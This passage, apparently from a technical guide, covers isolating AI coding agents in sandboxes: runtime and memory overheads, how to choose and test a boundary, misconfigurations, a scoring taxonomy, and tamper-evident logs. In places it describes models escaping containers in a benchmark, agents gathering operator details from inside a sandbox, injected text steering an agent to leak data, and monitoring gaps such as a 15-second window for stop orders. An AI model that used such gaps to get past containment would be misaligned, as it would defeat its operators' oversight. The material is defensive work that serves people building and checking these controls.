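*Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to opening a TCP connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads, while a reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 ms. Its author, an executive at a healthcare company, concludes that the overhead hardly affects response times. The figures are approximate, and the paper doesn't explain how they were measured. The company had not finished migrating to the gVisor cluster when the paper appeared.

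The conclusion is reasonable for agents that mostly call remote services. An installation that opens 40 connections would take at most 0.2 seconds longer. The conclusion holds less well for a coding agent, which has to wait for its tests. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, tools took 20 to 35% of active time, depending on the model. If gVisor made every tool 40% slower, the agent's active time would grow by 8 to 14%. This estimate is pessimistic because only work with many system calls slows down noticeably.

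The slowdown from Airlock, the design with a second confidential VM for the supervisor, depends on the task. Abdollahi and colleagues report that the average local tool call took 23% longer, up from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds. Disk-heavy tasks did not slow down, but calls took 20% longer in memory-heavy tasks and 39% longer in network-heavy ones.

The choice of policy can also affect speed more than the choice of product. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, while Docker reached about 76% of that speed. But when a Sandlock rule specifies hosts instead of ports, the supervisor must handle every message, and a short exchange between two local programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. Docker added no measurable delay to the same exchange. The tests in the running example make no outside connections, so they need no host rules and avoid this delay.

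A developer can settle most of these questions by running the repository's own test suite with and without the boundary, then comparing the times.

### Why agents use memory unevenly

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, with only the harness in memory. It then runs a compiler or test suite that may need gigabytes for a second or two. Zheng and colleagues measured a steady 185 MB for the harness and peaks of 2 to 4 GB in the heaviest tasks. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Average processor use was below 14% of one core.

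This limits *density*, the number of sandboxes that fit on one host. A server with 128 GB of memory holds 32 agents if each reserves 4 GB, or 16 if each reserves the 8 GB in the specification. Nearly 500 would fit if each needed 264 MB, but a few simultaneous test runs could then exhaust the host's memory.

A fixed memory limit near peak use leaves most of the memory unused, while one near average use makes the kernel kill a process during the first large test. If the harness runs in the same sandbox, the agent may also lose its conversation. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, only the test fails, but the harness should report to the model that memory ran out.

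Other workloads use memory more steadily. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that coding tasks in fresh containers peaked at 2 to 4 times their average memory, while tools for document retrieval and web search peaked within 1% of their average because one container kept its data loaded. The coding tasks used little memory, peaking at 9 to 156 MB. Operators should therefore measure their own workload before deciding how many agents to put on a host.

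### Tide: returning memory from a running guest

Virtual machines make the problem worse. When a process in a guest exits, the guest's kernel reclaims its memory, but the host may keep that memory reserved for the guest. With a container, the host's kernel reclaims the memory itself when the process exits.

The host can move memory that has not been used recently to disk, but from outside it cannot distinguish the memory of a waiting harness, which the guest will need again, from that of a finished test, which the host could discard. The host can also reduce the guest's memory, but then the next test may not fit. Hosts use 2 MB pages for speed, and the guest mixes both kinds of data within them, so the host cannot release one kind without splitting the page.

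Tide, by Wu and colleagues, has the guest report what its memory is for. It divides the memory into *arenas*, groups of whole 2 MB blocks that belong either to the harness or to a single tool call. A small program called Anchor, which stays outside these arenas, makes the model requests and starts the tools:

1. The harness passes a model request to Anchor and waits.
2. If the wait is long enough and no other agent is using the harness's arena, Anchor suspends the harness and asks the host to move that arena to disk.
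3. When the model finishes its reasoning, Anchor has the host load the memory back, so that the harness can resume without delay.
4. If the model requests a tool, Anchor starts it in a new arena. Trivial commands such as `ls` skip this.
5. When the tool and all its child processes have exited, Anchor saves the output and tells the host to discard the arena.

Wu and colleagues replayed six tasks with three harnesses in Firecracker, using one recorded run per task and harness. They measured the harness's share of host memory over time, after subtracting what was in use at the start:

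| Harness | Reduction in memory use | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

These percentages leave out the memory in use at the start, so the whole guest shrank by a smaller percentage. The tools in these tasks also needed little memory, so the results are better evidence about moving idle harnesses to disk than about discarding what a large test run leaves in memory. Tide needs changes to the guest's kernel, the VMM and the harness, and its new channel between guest and host gives hostile code another interface to attack.

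The coding agent would gain little from Tide, because its harness runs outside the guest. Hosted services that run the harness and tools together are more likely to use it.

### TenonAgent: removing idle sandboxes

TenonAgent deletes the sandbox between actions. It keeps the conversation in a controller outside the sandbox and saves the agent's files to durable storage. When the next action is ready, it builds a new sandbox and restores the files.

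Removing a sandbox between actions is safe only if nothing important remains in its memory. TenonAgent therefore checks that all the action's processes have ended, that no later action depends on a background service or open connection, and that every file the agent needs is in a designated directory. It deletes the sandbox only after saving a recovery record, and keeps it if any check fails. For example, it would keep a sandbox running a temporary database needed by the next test command. In live runs on software tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that TenonAgent could remove the sandbox during 93.4% of the pauses between actions.

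While memory is plentiful, TenonAgent keeps most idle sandboxes. When memory runs short, it removes those it can rebuild and becomes stricter about starting new actions. For each action, it predicts average and peak memory and reserves an amount between the two:

```
reserved = (1 - a) × average + a × peak
a        = memory already reserved ÷ planned capacity, at most 1
```

For an action with a predicted average of 300 MB and a peak of 1,500 MB, TenonAgent reserves 900 MB when half of the planned capacity is taken, and 1,500 MB when all of it is taken. Predictions can be wrong, so TenonAgent also monitors running sandboxes and withholds processor time from some whose memory use is growing too fast. This slows the growth but does not free memory already in use.

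Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs in a virtual machine with 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. A batch of scientific tasks took 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent and 43.4 minutes without any control. Much of the difference came from runs that ran out of memory and had to restart. With 8 processors and 16 GB, a batch of training tasks took 9.3 minutes with TenonAgent and 9.6 without, so the benefit almost disappears when memory is sufficient. In the heaviest burst, all submitted tasks finished even though their peak memory use added up to 8.6 times the host's memory.

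The method also worked with Firecracker microVMs. TenonAgent completed every attempt, compared with 20 to 70% for uncontrolled microVMs, and finished 2 to 4.8 times faster than the best fixed limit that avoided failures. In live runs with two Qwen models, accuracy was about the same with and without TenonAgent.

It also ran up to 37 times faster than a controller that Zheng and colleagues designed for agents. That comparison mostly shows how much a tight soft memory limit can slow tasks down. Zhang and colleagues set the limit for supposedly small tasks at 400 MB, and the kernel kept slowing any task that needed more.

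For a single agent, keeping the sandbox was faster because nothing had to be rebuilt. With 20 agents at once, the retained memory slowed the host so much that keeping sandboxes was no longer faster. A developer with a laptop should therefore keep the test environment for the step, while a busy service should be able to remove idle ones. TenonAgent does not keep or remove sandboxes for security reasons. It keeps a sandbox whenever memory allows, so an operator who wants hostile processes gone after each command has to force the removal. Even then, the saved files can carry altered code into the next sandbox.

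### Inconvenience and adoption

A boundary only helps if developers use it. In the survey by Prasakis, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 never had.

Of the 33 current and former users asked about difficulties, eight named having to set up their tools and logins again, eight named ports and networking, and seven named sharing files with the host. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. Six of the seven who had stopped using it said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

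The answers were mostly preset and a third of the sample worked in security, so the survey is only informal evidence. It suggests that inconvenience drives people away more than slowness does, and that cutting another 100 ms from startup would bring few of them back. Inconvenience does not explain everyone's choice, since of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and only four had found it too difficult. Seven relied on their agent's built-in sandbox, so the true share with some boundary may be higher than the headline figure.

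The practical choice for a team is a prepared environment that starts with the agent and already contains the project's tools. Prasakis compared five local microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 such conveniences. Docker's product and SideKernel, which he developed, passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Because he also ran the tests himself, the scores are more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

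### From five questions to a boundary

The strength of the boundary should depend on the code, the other users of the machine and the data the code can reach. If these factors require different boundaries, the strongest one applies. When calls are frequent, it is better to keep each environment longer than to weaken its boundary.

| Question | Answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| How far does anyone trust the code? | Familiar tests and packages | Kernel rules, such as bubblewrap or Seatbelt |
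| | Packages nobody has vetted | A trimmed microVM, or gVisor where virtualisation is unavailable |
| | Code likely to attack the boundary | A trimmed microVM on a separate physical machine |
| Who shares the machine? | Other customers | A separate kernel for each task, and whole processor cores |
| What could an escape expose? | Credentials or other projects | Move unvetted code to a host without them |
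| How often does the agent call tools? | Many short calls | Keep the strong boundary for the step, with a fresh light one for each command |
| Which devices does the work need? | A GPU | A virtual machine that controls the whole card |
| | Native Mac software | Seatbelt or a macOS guest, since a Linux microVM cannot run it |

On a laptop, bubblewrap starts quickly enough to use for every command. A service for many customers has to assume that some of their code is hostile, and its main overhead is memory. Ghosh chose Firecracker for Tracekit Box because he considers it the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

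A cyber evaluation, which tests how well a model can attack computer systems, differs from both because the model may look for a way out of its confinement as part of its task. Speed hardly matters, so the operator can accept several seconds or even minutes of preparation for each run.

| | Developer's laptop | Service for many customers | Cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The team's tests and known packages | Anything customers submit | Attack tools written by the model |
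| Others on the machine | None | Other customers | None |
| Data at risk | SSH key, other repositories | Every customer's source code | Test answers, other people's systems |
| Tool calls | About 200 short ones | Many agents, with uneven memory use | Long runs |
| Devices | None | Usually none | None beyond disks and a control channel |
| Boundary | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt; unvetted packages go to a microVM on another host | One Firecracker microVM per task on physical servers, or gVisor on rented virtual machines | A trimmed microVM on its own physical machine, with simultaneous multithreading off and outside connections blocked at a network switch |
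| Lifetime | Fresh for each command | One task, with removal of idle guests when memory is short | One run, then delete the guest and its disks |
| Main cost | About 6 s per 200 commands | Memory reserved for peaks | A dedicated machine and slower preparation |

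## Checking that the boundary holds

A coding agent edits files and runs tests just as well when its sandbox has failed to start, so a reviewer can't tell from its behaviour whether it is confined. The reviewer has to confirm that isolation is on, attempt a forbidden action for each line of the specification, and look for settings that undo the boundary.

### Failing open and failing closed

A control *fails open* if the agent keeps running when the control breaks down, and *fails closed* if the agent stops. Claude Code's sandbox fails open: if it cannot start, commands run unconfined unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may also retry it outside, with the user's approval. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` ends these retries, though commands listed in `excludedCommands` still run outside. Anthropic lets companies fix these values centrally,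 so that a developer's own settings cannot override them:

```
{ "sandbox": { "enabled": true,
               "failIfUnavailable": true,
               "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false } }
```

Settings show only what should happen. To see what does happen on Linux, the reviewer can have the agent's own shell tool run three commands and compare the output with an ordinary terminal:

```
readlink /proc/self/ns/net
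grep -E 'NoNewPrivs|Seccomp:' /proc/self/status
uname -r
```

In the bubblewrap sandbox, the first command prints a different network namespace from the one the terminal uses. The second prints 1 for `NoNewPrivs` and 2 for `Seccomp`, where 2 means that a filter is active. In a microVM, the third prints the guest's kernel version, which usually differs from the host's.

These results can be out of date by the next session. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that repeats such checks at every launch, before any user input or model call. The agent's process tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, contact an unauthorised address and inspect the process that supervises it. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends a similar self-test, followed by a signed record of the policy and tools in force.

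### A harmless test for each line

Each test needs two comparisons. The forbidden action should succeed outside the sandbox; otherwise, a misspelt path would look like a working boundary. A permitted action of the same kind should succeed inside; otherwise, a sandbox that blocks everything would pass.

For the file test, the developer creates a marker file that contains nothing secret. For the network test, the forbidden host should be a server the developer controls, because its log shows whether anything arrived, even if the command inside the sandbox reported an error. The table gives the expected results for the bubblewrap script and the proxies used for installation and the push.

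| Line of the specification | Test from inside | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | Read the marker file in the home directory | "No such file or directory" |
| Writable paths | Create a file in `.git/hooks` | "Read-only file system" |
| Destinations during tests | Connect to the developer's server by its address, ignoring any proxy settings | "Network is unreachable", and nothing in the server's log |
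| | Connect to the host's database port | "Connection refused" |
| Destinations during installation | Ask the proxy for an unlisted host, then for the cloud metadata address | The proxy refuses both |
| Credentials | List the names of environment variables and look for the Docker socket | No tokens and no socket |
| | Send the broker's placeholder in the wrong header | The proxy blocks the request |
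| Memory | Fill 9 GB | The kernel kills the process |
| Processes | Start 600 `sleep` commands | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Disk | Write 21 GB | "No space left on device" or "Disk quota exceeded" |
| Time | Run `sleep 1000` | The command ends after 15 minutes |
| Lifetime | Look for a file that an earlier task left in `/tmp` | The file is missing |
| Human approval | Push a harmless commit before approval | The proxy refuses the push |

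The script will fail the disk test until the developer adds a quota. The memory test needs a host with more than 9 GB free. On a smaller machine, the developer can test with a limit of 200 MB and check the configured value separately.

The wording of the error matters because an unexpected message may mean that something other than the boundary, such as ordinary file permissions, stopped the test. The expected error is "Permission denied" for Landlock, "Operation not permitted" for Seatbelt, and a file-not-found error for a mount namespace.

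The reviewer should repeat the file and network tests through every tool the agent has, including the built-in file reader and each MCP server. It also helps to check what can be learned from inside the sandbox. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, let OpenClaw explore a sandbox with no outside network access except to language models. The agent found the organisation's name, the operator's full name and details of the cloud infrastructure, partly from domain names in certificates and network settings.

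Automated tests take little time to repeat. Tracekit Box's 13 checks run after every code change, and Ghosh reports that they take 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the virtual machine.

### What a passed test leaves open

A refusal shows that one attempt failed under one configuration. Ghosh points out that each of his checks covers a single representative case. For example, a program can write the metadata address in many forms, and only his separate tests with random input cover the variants.

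Testing that forbidden hosts are blocked also does not detect misuse of permitted ones. Claude Cowork would have passed such a test even when files were leaving through Anthropic's own servers, which it was permitted to reach.

Acceptance tests also do not search for unknown flaws in the kernel or the VMM, as a capable attacker would. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026) reported that models tested on its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, escaped from containers with known weaknesses. Harder scenarios held under the tested conditions, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. Later models are more capable. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview improved significantly on earlier models in simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. Defenders should therefore remove known weaknesses first and should not assume that the harder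 scenarios will keep holding.

### Misconfigurations to look for

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups and found that 15.4% had at least one of two known weaknesses: an MCP package with no fixed version, or advance approval for broad command execution. Without a fixed version, new code can enter without any change to the configuration. According to the study, a scanner must also interpret permission rules exactly as the agent program does. Correcting the handling of one documented exception changed the counts, even where the scanner and a separate audit had agreed.

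*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes the properties of an isolation engine from how a deployed product uses it. A product can use a sound engine and still expose the host through one mount. For example, an audit of *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that set up software deployments, found that an early configuration exposed the grader's Docker socket to processes on the agent's side. The developers replaced that configuration and now test the isolation with live probes.

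For each item below, the reviewer should expect either a correction or a written reason:

- The Docker socket, or another socket of a privileged service, is visible inside.
- A container runs with `--privileged`, added capabilities or the host's network.
- The home directory is readable, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`.
- Access tokens are in environment variables. Claude Code passes its environment to sandboxed commands by default, and `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes only Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials.
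- The agent can write to shell start-up files or to directories where other programs look for commands.
- The network allowlist contains wildcards or whole code-hosting sites.
- The list of commands exempt from the sandbox has grown.
- `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` is on, although no outer container or virtual machine provides the real boundary.
- A Kubernetes pod has no runtime class, receives a service account token, or names its image by a tag that can change.
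- A cluster rule lets requests through when the cluster cannot evaluate it. Podala Narasimha sets `failurePolicy: Fail` to prevent this.
- A virtual machine has nested virtualisation, shared folders or devices that the task doesn't need.

### Scoring the running example

A reviewer can't judge how strong a deployment's isolation is from the word "sandboxed" alone. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, announced a scoring scheme for comparing such claims, which georgebuilds had published as a GitHub repository. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the scheme to March 2026.

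The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- **0**: nothing enforces a limit.
- **1**: the confined process can ignore or bypass the limit, or an escape hatch exists.
- **2**: a separate program enforces the limit. The confined process cannot bypass it, but the operator can reconfigure it.
- **3**: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can relax it during the session.
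- **4**: the processor's virtualisation enforces the limit, or the protected resource is absent from the sandbox.

A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures how finely a developer can set each limit. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, lists strength scores for common mechanisms. Applied to the test step, it gives roughly these results:

| Layer | Bubblewrap on the laptop | MicroVM on a separate host | Reason |
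|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | 3 | 4 | Namespaces and a seccomp filter; a separate kernel |
| 2. Resource limits | 3 | 4 | Cgroups, though without a disk limit; a virtual machine of fixed size |
| 3. Files | 3 | 4 | Selected mounts; separate disks |
| 4. Network | 3 | 4 | Empty network namespace; no network card |
| 5. Credentials | 3 | 4 | Hidden by the mounts; absent from the guest and its host |
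| 6. Action governance | – | – | Only the developer's approval, which does not count |
| 7. Logging | 2 | 2 | The harness logs each tool call outside the boundary |

Having no network would normally score 4, but on the laptop it scores 3 because the guide caps a layer's score at that of the compute isolation it depends on. During installation, the network score is lower in both columns, probably 2, because a proxy that the operator can reconfigure controls access.

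The taxonomy then derives a verdict for each threat from minimum scores, and some verdicts are too generous. It counts both versions as fully defended against an escape because that requires only a 3 for compute isolation, which bubblewrap gets even though it shares the laptop's kernel. gVisor also gets a 3. Any virtual machine appears to earn a 4 however many devices it emulates, although an ordinary one failed in the August test. The taxonomy also counts both versions as fully defended against data theft, but that verdict covers only the test step, not the push.

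A score also depends on the evidence behind it. georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, but the guide caps a layer with an escape hatch at 1. Retrying commands outside the sandbox seems to be an escape hatch, so the 3 fits only a configuration that forbids such retries. TechRadar's author says nearly all the published product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. After the Hugging Face incident, he tried to score OpenAI's evaluation environment from public statements but mostly could not, because the statements left out several layers. The seven layers may be most useful as questions to ask a vendor.

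The project's `ast-probe` program scores a sandbox from inside without destructive tests. It cannot detect logs kept outside the boundary, so it would score the running example too low on the seventh layer. It may also misclassify a virtual machine with a plain kernel as a process with no isolation.

The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials, and it does not score how quickly a person learns of a problem. A TechRadar article criticises both omissions. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) widens the fifth layer from credentials to data protection in general. That suits the running example, where the database rows are sensitive but not credentials.

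georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. The combined score is too high if the stronger product covers only some of the agent's tools.

### Updates, logs and guest visibility

A boundary that passed every test can become unsafe when somebody publishes a flaw in the host's kernel or the VMM. After installing the fix, the operator has to restart the host to load a new kernel, unless the system supports live patching. `uname -r` on the host shows which kernel version is running. A VMM process that started before an update keeps running the old code, so the operator has to end existing guests. Memory snapshots contain the old guest kernel and need rebuilding. The operator should then rerun the acceptance tests.

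Tracekit Box downloads specific versions of Firecracker and the guest kernel and checks each file's cryptographic hash. This keeps out altered copies, but someone still has to update the versions when a fix is released.

Logs also need protection from the agent. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no record of security events in 40% of the projects it surveyed, and tamper-evident records in only 5%. The coding agent's harness should send its log to a machine where neither the agent nor the tests can change it, much as Airlock sends entries to an external ledger. The log should include tool calls, proxy decisions, approvals and the policy in force. Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that when planted text steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

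Virtual machines make monitoring harder. The security software that companies install on employees' computers sees Claude Cowork's local virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

A monitor installed in the guest would detect every process that `pytest` starts, but hostile code with administrator rights could stop the monitor or feed it false information. Ghosh therefore records events only on the host, through which the guest's commands, connections and file changes have to pass. A team can use both monitoring methods, as long as it treats reports from inside the guest as unreliable after a compromise.

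### Tracekit Box's signed record

Tracekit Box adds a *signer*, a separate program that the guest cannot reach. The signer checks each request against its policy and signs the decision before a command from the host starts, a connection opens, or a changed file returns to the repository. A chain of cryptographic hashes links the records, so anyone who has the exported file can detect later changes without contacting the operator.

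The system fails closed. It does not start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses to run without records, and it refuses all later requests if the signer stops responding. If it cannot save a record that a reviewer would need, such as the use of a secret, it stops the virtual machine and notes the loss.

In the 13 automated checks, the signer refused a command that would have shut it down, and the exported record passed verification. Ghosh also published the record of a demonstration he ran by hand, which has 102 entries, including signed decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. Tracekit Box held one connection for approval and refused it when nobody approved it. It also refused a request to the metadata address.

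The signer in these tests ran under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box. The agent could not forge records, but another program under that account could have. Running the signer under its own account removes this weakness, and a witness on another machine can expose later changes to the records.

The record covers only what crosses the boundary. If the coding agent runs a script that starts a hundred programs, the record shows one command and any connections those programs made. It doesn't show what they sent to a permitted host over an encrypted connection that the proxy doesn't read. Ghosh says that verification shows the record is intact but doesn't prove that the job was correct or harmless. He has not yet measured how much the signer slows a job, or asked a capable agent to try to escape.

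Tracekit Box may also take about 15 seconds to detect a stop order from the signer, because after the first minute it checks for such orders only about every 15 seconds. A script could finish sending a repository to a permitted host in that time.
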